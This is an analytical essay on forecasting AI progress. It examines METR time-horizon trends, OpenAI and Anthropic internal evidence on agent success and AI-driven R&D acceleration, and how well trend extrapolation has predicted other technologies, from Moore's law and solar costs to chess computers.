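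The 80% horizon estimate has a poor basis because it is extrapolated far beyond two success rates that are both below 50%. The estimate hardly moved, and at that pace it would double only every 19 months, with reliable work falling further and further behind. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the estimate would have been 36 minutes, more than double the estimate from the actual results. A trustworthy 80% figure has to come from short tasks, where agents succeed that often.

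A more general problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in those choices. The choices matter because success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site ixbt, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and testing environments for models.

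An invented example shows how large the effect could be. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks and code for running models makes up the rest, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to 40%, the rate rises to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. This is a concern for OpenAI's figures because the September post reports that agents' use had grown notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which they later scored best. The bias could also run the other way if people come to trust the agents and hand over harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI could separate changes in the task mix from improvement in the agents by recalculating every month's success rate with a fixed mix of tasks, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

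### How researchers value agents that often fail

An agent that fails more than half of its three-hour tasks can still be valuable to someone who can step in. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. The October figure comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Each day, the agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher.

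OpenAI also asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The AI Futures Project defines its automated coder by a similar choice, in which a company would give up all its software engineers to keep the AI. Giving up 40% is a large part of the way to that threshold, but the choice was hypothetical and the teams would have kept most of their people. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

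The researchers did not think agents could replace their judgment. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on the day of the November post, and some of those who worked on its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas together with OpenAI's agent Codex. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack "research taste". METR found much the same when it gave models judgment tasks on TH2. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

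These records make it hard to pick a horizon at which AI begins to matter to research. OpenAI's researchers already depend on systems that can't reliably finish an afternoon's work alone. This works because the researchers can divide the work, check the results and take over when something goes wrong.

### Naam's case that the gap is large and growing

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the same records to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts built on it, badly mislead people about what AI can do. After adjusting the data in the agents' favour, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success at OpenAI. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. By his estimate,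 the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam accepts that the charts may be correct about the benchmark, but he objects that people read them as descriptions of real work. He also acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* both expected a gap between benchmark results and real work and discussed it, so the dispute is over the gap's size and direction.

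Much of the 33-fold gap may arise because the two figures measure different people's time. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take skilled newcomers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, dividing the gap by METR's factor of 5 to 18 reduces it to about two- to seven-fold. Redwood Research separately estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter on companies' internal tasks than on METR's suite, which falls in that range. But OpenAI says only that the classifier estimates the time "a human" would need. If that means a newcomer, almost the whole gap needs another explanation.

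The conversion from the capability index adds more uncertainty. Naam's ratio implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours at 80% success, but the longest on the version of METR's chart he shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Comparing that measured horizon with 16 minutes would give a 15-fold gap. OpenAI's October models were newer and probably better than Mythos Preview, so this comparison isn't quite fair to Naam. Still, about half of his ratio depends on a rule of thumb that nobody has tested at horizons that long.

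Vague or impossible requests are another possible cause. METR checks that its tasks are possible and clearly described, but a busy researcher may not. Even a small share of such requests can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent always fails on 15% of requests for this reason and follows METR's curve, with a steepness of 1, on the rest. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it has to succeed at 94% of the rest. Its 80% horizon is then one sixteenth of its underlying 50% horizon, instead of a quarter. The bad requests therefore shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of four, but the 50% horizon by only 30%.

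Naam tries to correct for unclear or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and he reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions much. People outside the company can't easily tell how large the correction should be, and small differences in it matter a great deal at 80%.

More importantly, he claims that the gap is growing. Between June and October, he writes, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than either the extended METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. Newcomer time and a constant share of hopeless requests wouldn't explain the slow growth, because each would shorten every month's horizon by a constant factor. A change in what people delegate could explain it. In the example above, if the hopeless share rose from 5% to 15% as researchers made more ambitious requests, the measured 80% horizon would stay flat while the agents' underlying horizon tripled.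 Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

Naam has therefore shown that an 80% horizon on METR's chart is not a reliable measure of how long a task a company can safely hand over. His evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. It comes from a few months at one company, where the kind of work was changing, and that company's horizon at 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's.

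A distant forecast depends heavily on which of these describes real work. A 50% horizon of 2.2 hours must double 6.2 times to reach a working month. At five months per doubling, that would happen around the middle of 2029, about two years later than METR's own trend implies after the November results. The 80% horizon of 16 minutes must double 9.3 times. It would reach a month in 2030 if it also doubled every five months, but not until about 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, a month of this work also corresponds to considerably more than a month on METR's scale.

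### The pace of progress inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic concerns the growth rate more than the gap. If AI is speeding up AI research, horizons should start to double faster, and extending the past trend will give dates that are too late. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined the company's test scores, computing use and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

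The main result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

The estimate varies with the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its position, in which case some of the apparent acceleration was catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

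Toby Ord reached 1.4 in a different way. According to Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Fitting one straight line through that jump makes it look like a faster rate. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic had let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

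OpenAI's record suggests a smaller acceleration. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Even if the two were directly comparable, the acceleration would be only 17%, at a company whose researchers use agents very heavily. TechRadar notes that the indexes combine different benchmarks, and OpenAI also restricted and paused some of its training during the summer. These figures don't refute METR's result, but they are a reason not to assume that every leading company has doubled its pace.

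The index's easily graded tasks may overstate progress, but they can also miss some of it. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In METR's view, new data, more staff or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not have sustained it for a year. The timing also fits, because the change began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

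The staff's estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already asked the company to use larger samples, different framing and finer answer options in its surveys. Developers in the 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI was saving them time, which helps explain METR's caution.

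Even if the figure of 12 were accurate for individuals, the company as a whole would not be 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up half of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the other half alone, a project that used to take 100 days takes 54, which is 1.8 times as fast. The half that AI doesn't speed up takes 50 of those 54 days. At an AI company, that half might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

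METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If the index has risen at about the same faster rate throughout, those other causes must have faded about as fast as AI replaced them. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR says in the public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

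Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one. The company bases this claim partly on what it expects from its next models, so the claim is only partly a second measurement.

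The main rival explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that this appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this explanation out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. The two explanations also overlap, since a company that buys its researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of agent time a year is both spending more and using more AI.

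They have different consequences for a forecast, because spending can't keep accelerating for long, while research by AI could produce AI that does research faster. To see how much this matters, suppose that horizons normally double every four months, and that the doubling speeds up in proportion to the index. The best reported public horizon, 40 hours, is 5.6 doublings short of a working year.

| Assumption | Time to a one-year horizon |
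|---|---|
| No acceleration | 23 months |
| 1.4 times the normal pace, and lasting | 16 months |
| 1.9 times the normal pace, and lasting | 12 months |
| 1.9 times the normal pace for six months, then normal | 17 months |

If AI speeds up AI research, the pace will rise further and even 12 months is too long. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent this within a year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the conclusion. If a burst of spending caused most of the acceleration, the last row is closer to the truth, and a forecaster who extended the past year's pace would expect a one-year horizon about five months too early. The error would grow with each further doubling, because the forecaster would keep allowing about two months for doublings that took four.

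## How well trend extrapolation has worked for other technologies

METR's trend goes back only to 2019 and has already changed pace once, so it can't show how often such trends last. Other technologies have much longer records. The best evidence comes from researchers who applied the same forecasting method to dozens of cost series, because a few famous successes could be cherry-picked. They found that steady exponential trends usually continue, and that forecast errors grow fairly regularly as forecasts look further ahead. But they forecast costs from past costs, which is easier than forecasting when a machine will be able to do someone's job.

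### Moore's law as a forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on an integrated circuit had been doubling every year. He projected that this would continue for at least another decade, which implies a thousandfold increase. In 1975 he lowered his forecast for the next decade to one doubling every two years, and this corrected forecast is the version of Moore's law that most people know. It implies a 32-fold increase over the decade, so if the slower rate was right, a forecast using the original rate would have been 32 times too high by 1985.

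The corrected version of Moore's law lasted for decades. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and used the fit to predict counts for the next four years. All the actual counts fell inside their prediction intervals, though four years is a short test for a trend fitted to 44 years of data.

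Most people cared more about the speed of their computers than about the number of transistors. Farmer and Lafond (2015) explain in *How predictable is technological progress?* that smaller transistors also ran faster and used less power, so people took Moore's law to mean that computing speed would double every 18 months. Around 2005, engineers became unable to shrink transistors without producing more heat per unit of chip area. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, levelled off, while transistor counts kept rising. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which speeds up a program only if its work can be divided among them.

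Improvements in computers' energy efficiency slowed as well. The number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, but after 2000 it doubled only every 2.6 years. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2000 to 2010 would have expected an 80-fold gain, but the actual gain was 14-fold.

Extrapolating the growth in transistor counts from 2000 would have predicted later counts well, but using the same curve to predict clock speeds would have failed within a few years. Similarly, METR's time horizons might stay on trend while the amount of work that people can hand over to AI stops keeping up. Naam believes this has already begun.

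### Sixty-two technologies and six laws

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) examined whether Moore's law was a special case. The researchers collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels and beer. They used every series they could find that had at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data and a constant unit, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour. The longest series ran for 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit.

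They compared six proposed laws. The two best known are

Moore: y = B · e^(−mt)

Wright: y = B · x^(−w)

where y is the cost of a unit, t is time and x is the total number of units produced so far. B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Under Moore's law, generalised from transistors to costs, a technology gets cheaper by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, it gets cheaper by the same percentage each time total production doubles. Of the other four, one used annual production, one delayed Wright's law by a year, and two combined several causes.

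Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the later years and compared those forecasts with what happened. They dropped one law, which combined time with total production, because its forecasts had large and inconsistent errors even though it fitted the earlier data well.

The analysis used 37,745 forecast errors from the other five laws. Wright's law did best, closely followed by Moore's, but all five performed similarly. The size of the errors depended about ten times as much on the technology as on the law.

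The paper reports that the error typically grows by 2.5% a year, but that figure is for the square root of the error's logarithm. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, about 50% after ten years and a factor of three after twenty.

Moore's and Wright's laws do almost equally well because total production usually grows exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = w · g. For solar modules, pv magazine's *Solar still largely underestimated* (2021) cites a 23% fall in cost for every doubling of production since 1976, which makes w about 0.38. If total production doubles every 2.6 years, costs fall by about 10% a year, and the two laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign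 and a similar size.

Past data are therefore weak evidence of whether a technology improves because time passes or because people put more effort into it. The difference matters when effort changes. If solar production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict a much slower fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict that cost would keep falling at the same rate. METR's trend is like Moore's law because it plots horizons against dates. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which ties horizons to computing power, is closer to Wright's law. The two forecasts could look equally accurate for several years.

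### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond wanted to estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, so that forecasters could give realistic error bars. They began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, as well as crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar.

This selection makes the results look better than a forecaster could expect to achieve. Farmer and Lafond applied the test to each complete series, including years that a past forecaster could not have seen. Their error estimates therefore apply to technologies that improved over the whole period, and nobody knows in advance which ones those will be.

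They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks have permanent effects. Forecasters who instead fit a straight line to all the data assume that costs will return to the line after an unusual year. To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years.

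Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. First, τ new shocks will occur, and their variances add up to τK². Second, the forecaster has only estimated the average change. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Together these give

expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond also multiply this by (m − 1)/(m − 3) because the forecaster has to estimate K too, but that factor is the same at every distance.

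Suppose a forecaster has six yearly changes, about what METR had in March 2025. The bracket is 1 + 1/6, or 1.17, for a forecast one year ahead and 5 + 25/6, or 9.17, for a forecast five years ahead. The squared error is therefore 7.9 times as large at five years as at one, and the typical error is about 2.8 times as large. Farmer and Lafond's tests used five yearly changes, which take six years of data, and the typical error would then be 2.9 times as large. Beyond m years ahead, the second term is larger than the first, so most of the error comes from not knowing the true rate.

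To test the formula, they made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been under the formula. They then allowed part of each shock to carry over into the following year. With a carry-over of 0.63, the predictions matched the errors at nearly every distance. The value is doubtful, because the researchers chose it to produce that match and estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The model is better supported by the fact that a single value worked across all 20 years.

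The next table shows the typical error relative to the error one year ahead, for a forecaster with six yearly changes.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Carry-over of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, though few of the series were long enough to check this.

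### Applying the formula to time horizons

The table gives only relative errors. Converting them to actual errors requires K, and six years of time horizons are too few to estimate K well. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, so a forecaster can instead estimate K from the rate of improvement. K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate, measured in natural logarithms. That rate was 0.50 for transistors and 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies. METR's original doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a rate of 1.22, so time horizons grew faster than any of these technologies' costs fell.

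Extending the pattern to 1.22 gives a K of 0.95. The typical forecast would then be wrong by a factor of 2.8 after one year and 18 after five. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve on logarithmic scales, which gives a K of 0.59 and factors of 1.9 and 6 over the same periods. Both estimates go beyond the data, and they differ so much that the other technologies do little to narrow the likely error here.

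By February 2026, time horizons were nearly four times as long as METR's March 2025 trend had predicted. An error of that size is ordinary for such a fast-moving technology if we use the higher K, but with the lower K it would be rare and would suggest that the pace had really changed.

The same calculation suggests that METR's stated range was too narrow. Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon about four years later, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. The random walk gives an 80% interval three to five years wide, without counting uncertainty about whether the tasks represent real work.

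Time horizons may also break the formula's assumptions, most obviously that the average rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they used more years of data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried. METR's six-year trend should therefore have beaten the faster one since 2024, but it did worse. After a lasting change of rate, the error grows in proportion to time, so it is five times as large after five years as after one, instead of 2.8 times. The 53 cost series contain such breaks too, and Farmer and Lafond concluded that the breaks were not common or large enough to ruin the forecasts. But that conclusion is about the average over many technologies, and a forecaster of time horizons has only one.

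The recent data alone are also too short for the formula, which needs more than three yearly changes. With three or fewer, the estimate of K is so poor that the expected squared error, measured in units of that estimate, is infinite. The trend since 2024 covered about two yearly changes in early 2026 and still fewer than three in November. A forecaster could count quarters instead of years, but consecutive quarters may share a cause, such as the expansion of reinforcement learning, and would then provide less information than the same number of independent quarters.

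METR's estimates for single systems are also much rougher than price data. A random walk forecast starts from the latest value, which makes sense for a price that people know fairly exactly, but starting from one of METR's estimates carries all of its error into the future. Farmer and Lafond also regard finding a unit that doesn't change as a persistent problem in this kind of work, because a television set from one decade is not the same product as one from the next. Similarly, METR has changed its task suite twice in under two years.

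### Solar power and trends that reversed

Solar power is the best-known case in which extending a trend worked better than expert projections. In 2013 dollars, a watt of module capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The cost fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013.

Energy models nevertheless projected that solar costs would fall by an average of only 2.6% a year during the 2010s, and none of the projections exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, reaching about 20% of their original level after ten years. They would have reached 77% under the average projection and 35% under simple extrapolation at 10% a year. Extrapolation also overestimated the final cost, but its estimate was less than twice the actual cost, while the models' average was nearly four times the actual cost.

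Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* says one cause is that modellers have to choose a floor cost, the level at which they assume solar will stop getting cheaper. If the floor is too high, projected costs level off too early. The errors persist in newer work. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues, reviewed the cost assumptions in 40 studies, and pv magazine reports that about half of the projections for 2050 were on par with today's prices.

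Extrapolation doesn't always beat experts by this much. Another comparison checked expert forecasts and forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Both kinds of forecast were too pessimistic for five of the six, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The researchers warned against concluding that models generally do better than experts.

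Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth in solar energy use and noted that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had it supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2026 solar's share of the world's energy was still far below 20%. Past module costs were a good guide to later ones but a poor guide to how quickly countries would build solar plants, connect them to the grid and store their power.

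Other energy trends stopped or reversed. The cost of building coal-fired power plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980, so a forecaster who extended the decline at that point would have gotten the direction wrong. The price of coal itself has moved up and down by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend in 150 years. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive, while for several decades experts forecast costs that were too low by about a factor of three because they expected an improvement that the data did not show.

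### Trends compared with expert judgement

A few studies have graded large collections of old forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine features that might make a forecast more accurate. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. However, expert methods produced the largest number of forecasts whose events had happened. Quantitative methods may be more accurate partly because of the questions they suit, since a forecaster can extend a trend only if someone has already been measuring it.

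The accuracy of a forecast can depend heavily on its subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half of the forecasts were judged good and timely in a review, compared with about 80% of those on computers and communication. These fields had unusually steady exponential progress, which may have helped Kahn and Wiener even though they relied on judgement.

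Expert forecasts of military technology have also done well. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), checked forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". The magazine MIT Technology Review did worse with its lists of coming breakthroughs, according to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. That study recommends watching for technologies that are already improving rapidly, instead of picking promising scientific discoveries.

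None of these grades is very reliable. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the existing studies of forecasts of ten years or more and found that they shared serious weaknesses. Old forecasts are often too vague to mark right or wrong, and their writers seldom gave probabilities. Few studies compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. Without a baseline, an 80% success rate could reflect either skill or easy predictions.

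The hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues and by Farmer and Lafond avoid most of these problems, because anyone can compare a cost forecast with the actual cost. They also answer a narrower question than Kahn and Wiener did, who had to predict whether something would exist by a certain date. Anyone forecasting an automated coder has to do the same.

### Thresholds in the same unit

Farmer and Lafond do show how to turn a trend into a date. They imagine a competitor to solar modules whose price stays constant at one third of the 2013 solar price. With solar getting cheaper by 10% a year, the two prices meet after

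ln 3 ÷ 0.10 = 11 years

or in 2024. They can also calculate the probability that solar is cheaper in any given year, by combining the uncertainty in both prices.

Forecasters make the same calculation with time horizons. But Farmer and Lafond compare two prices in dollars per watt, so solar is cheaper by definition once the curves cross.

Forecasters can make an equally direct prediction about time horizons, such as when METR will measure a 50% horizon of 167 hours. The cost studies are relevant evidence for how accurate that prediction will be, but they provide no error bars for the further claim that a system with that horizon could take over a programmer's job. The same gap existed when forecasters used the growth of computing power to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. They could use Moore's law to estimate roughly how many transistors a chip would have, but they needed another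 source for how many transistors intelligence requires.

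## Past forecasts that dated a capability from a proxy trend

Many people before METR predicted when machines would gain a capability by extending a measured trend to a threshold, as time-horizon forecasts do. Some of the predicted dates have now passed. The best-documented forecasts are of when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and several came close.

### Chess ratings

Chess federations rate players by their results against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

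1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings predict an even match, and a lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%. Computers can play against rated people, so they get ratings on the same scale, and a forecaster can use the champion's own rating as the threshold.

Chess computers' ratings rose almost in a straight line, from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year (Moravec, 1998, *Robot*). Kurzweil (1992), in *A Formula for Intelligence*, gave a rate of 45 points a year and put the best machines at about 2600 and the world champion at 2800. He wrote only that computers would overtake people in "a few years", but at his rate the gap would close in 4.4 years, or by early 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997 (Chabris, *Brave New Chess World*).

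Other forecasters had used different methods:

| Forecast | Made in | Basis | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | Judgement | 1968 | 29 years early |
| David Levy's graph | 1986 | Ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Survey of 43 experts and strong players, median | 1989 | Mostly judgement | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| The same survey, mean | 1989 | Mostly judgement | 2005 | 8 years late |
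| Deep Blue's designers | 1990 | Computing speed | "Perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years early |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1992 | Ratings | Early 1997 (calculated) | A few months early |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The first forecast comes from *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. Levy's graph and the survey come from a 1991 book that Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, summarised for an internet newsgroup. (The survey's mean leaves out people who answered "never".)

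Both forecasts based on ratings were right to within three years. Levy, a chess master, evidently didn't trust his own graph, because he answered 2014 in the 1989 survey. Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, answered 2000 in the survey and gave a later date in the newsgroup discussion four years afterwards. He had spent a couple of years trying to teach his program when an isolated passed pawn is a strength or a weakness, and concluded that computers would need much better chess knowledge to beat Kasparov. The problem was real and unsolved, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching more positions, so Hyatt's first-hand knowledge of the problem seems to have made his forecast worse. *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (Horgan, 1996) quotes one of Deep Blue's programmers as saying that attempts to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably".

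### From computing speed to chess strength

In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Deep Blue's designers Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) extrapolated computing speed and then converted it into a chess rating. Looking one half-move further ahead meant examining about six times as many positions, and since the 1970s each extra half-move had added about 200 points. Their machine Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a level of about 2600. They planned a successor that would examine a billion a second, or 1,333 times as many, which was enough for four more half-moves (6⁴ is 1,296) and therefore 800 more points. They predicted a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's record.

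The successor took longer to build than expected, which accounts for most of the error in the date. The conversion from search depth to rating was also wrong. By its first match with Kasparov, in February 1996, the machine examined about 100 million positions a second. At 200 points per half-move, it should have been rated about 3150, or 250 points above Kasparov, and should have scored nearly five points out of six, but it scored only two.

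One match could be bad luck, but other evidence also suggests that extra speed raised ratings less at the top level. Hsu and colleagues' rule implies a gain of 77 points per doubling of speed. Robinson (1995) put the gain at about 40 points for ratings above 2500, and warned that nobody really knew how such a machine would do against the best grandmasters. At 40 points per doubling, the 1996 machine's predicted rating is almost level with Kasparov's. Later estimates also fell, from 50 points per doubling to about 30, in the decade before *The New Chess World Champion* (2014).

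Hsu and colleagues applied a rule from weaker chess programs to a range where nobody had tested it. This did them no harm because their plan aimed 500 points above the champion's rating, which left room for a large error. The rule for converting index points into time horizons also comes from weaker systems and is applied to an untested range.

### What a chess rating could not predict

Even with such a direct measure, the forecast's accuracy depends on which event it is judged against. Kasparov's defeat did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and placed Deep Blue only among the world's top four players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating. By that standard, Levy's graph was 12 years early and the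 survey's mean of 2005 was one year early. Whitley thought the survey question meant both winning the title and having the higher rating.

The chess trend also didn't predict progress in other games, let alone other kinds of thinking. Kurzweil noted in 1992 that searching through moves worked badly in the board game Go, and guessed that Go would need neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue's win. Hsu and colleagues wrote that many people expected a successful chess machine to show that thinking can be modelled. But after the 1996 match Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Horgan that chess had no bearing on whether computers can think.

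A chess rating was an unusually good proxy because it measured what forecasters wanted to predict, which was winning at chess against people. It did not have that advantage when used to predict something broader.

### Computing power and the brain

Forecasters who wanted a date for human-level AI had no such rating, so they compared computers with the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster hardware. He predicted that in the 2020s, cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain.

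Moravec derived his threshold from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the threshold at 100 trillion instructions a second.

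Moravec's hardware forecast, made a quarter of a century ahead, was very good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,600, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second at standard precision, though these operations aren't quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's computing speed by 2019. He estimated that speed at 20 million billion calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. A $1,000 graphics card in 2019 performed about 13 trillion calculations a second, so his hardware forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,500. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported the forecast but gave the brain's speed as 20 billion calculations a second,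 one-millionth of the book's figure.

Most of the difference between the two results comes from the threshold. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's, or 7.6 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, those doublings take more than 11 years. Neither man could check his estimate, because nobody had built a machine that did what a brain does.

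### Hardware dates and capability dates

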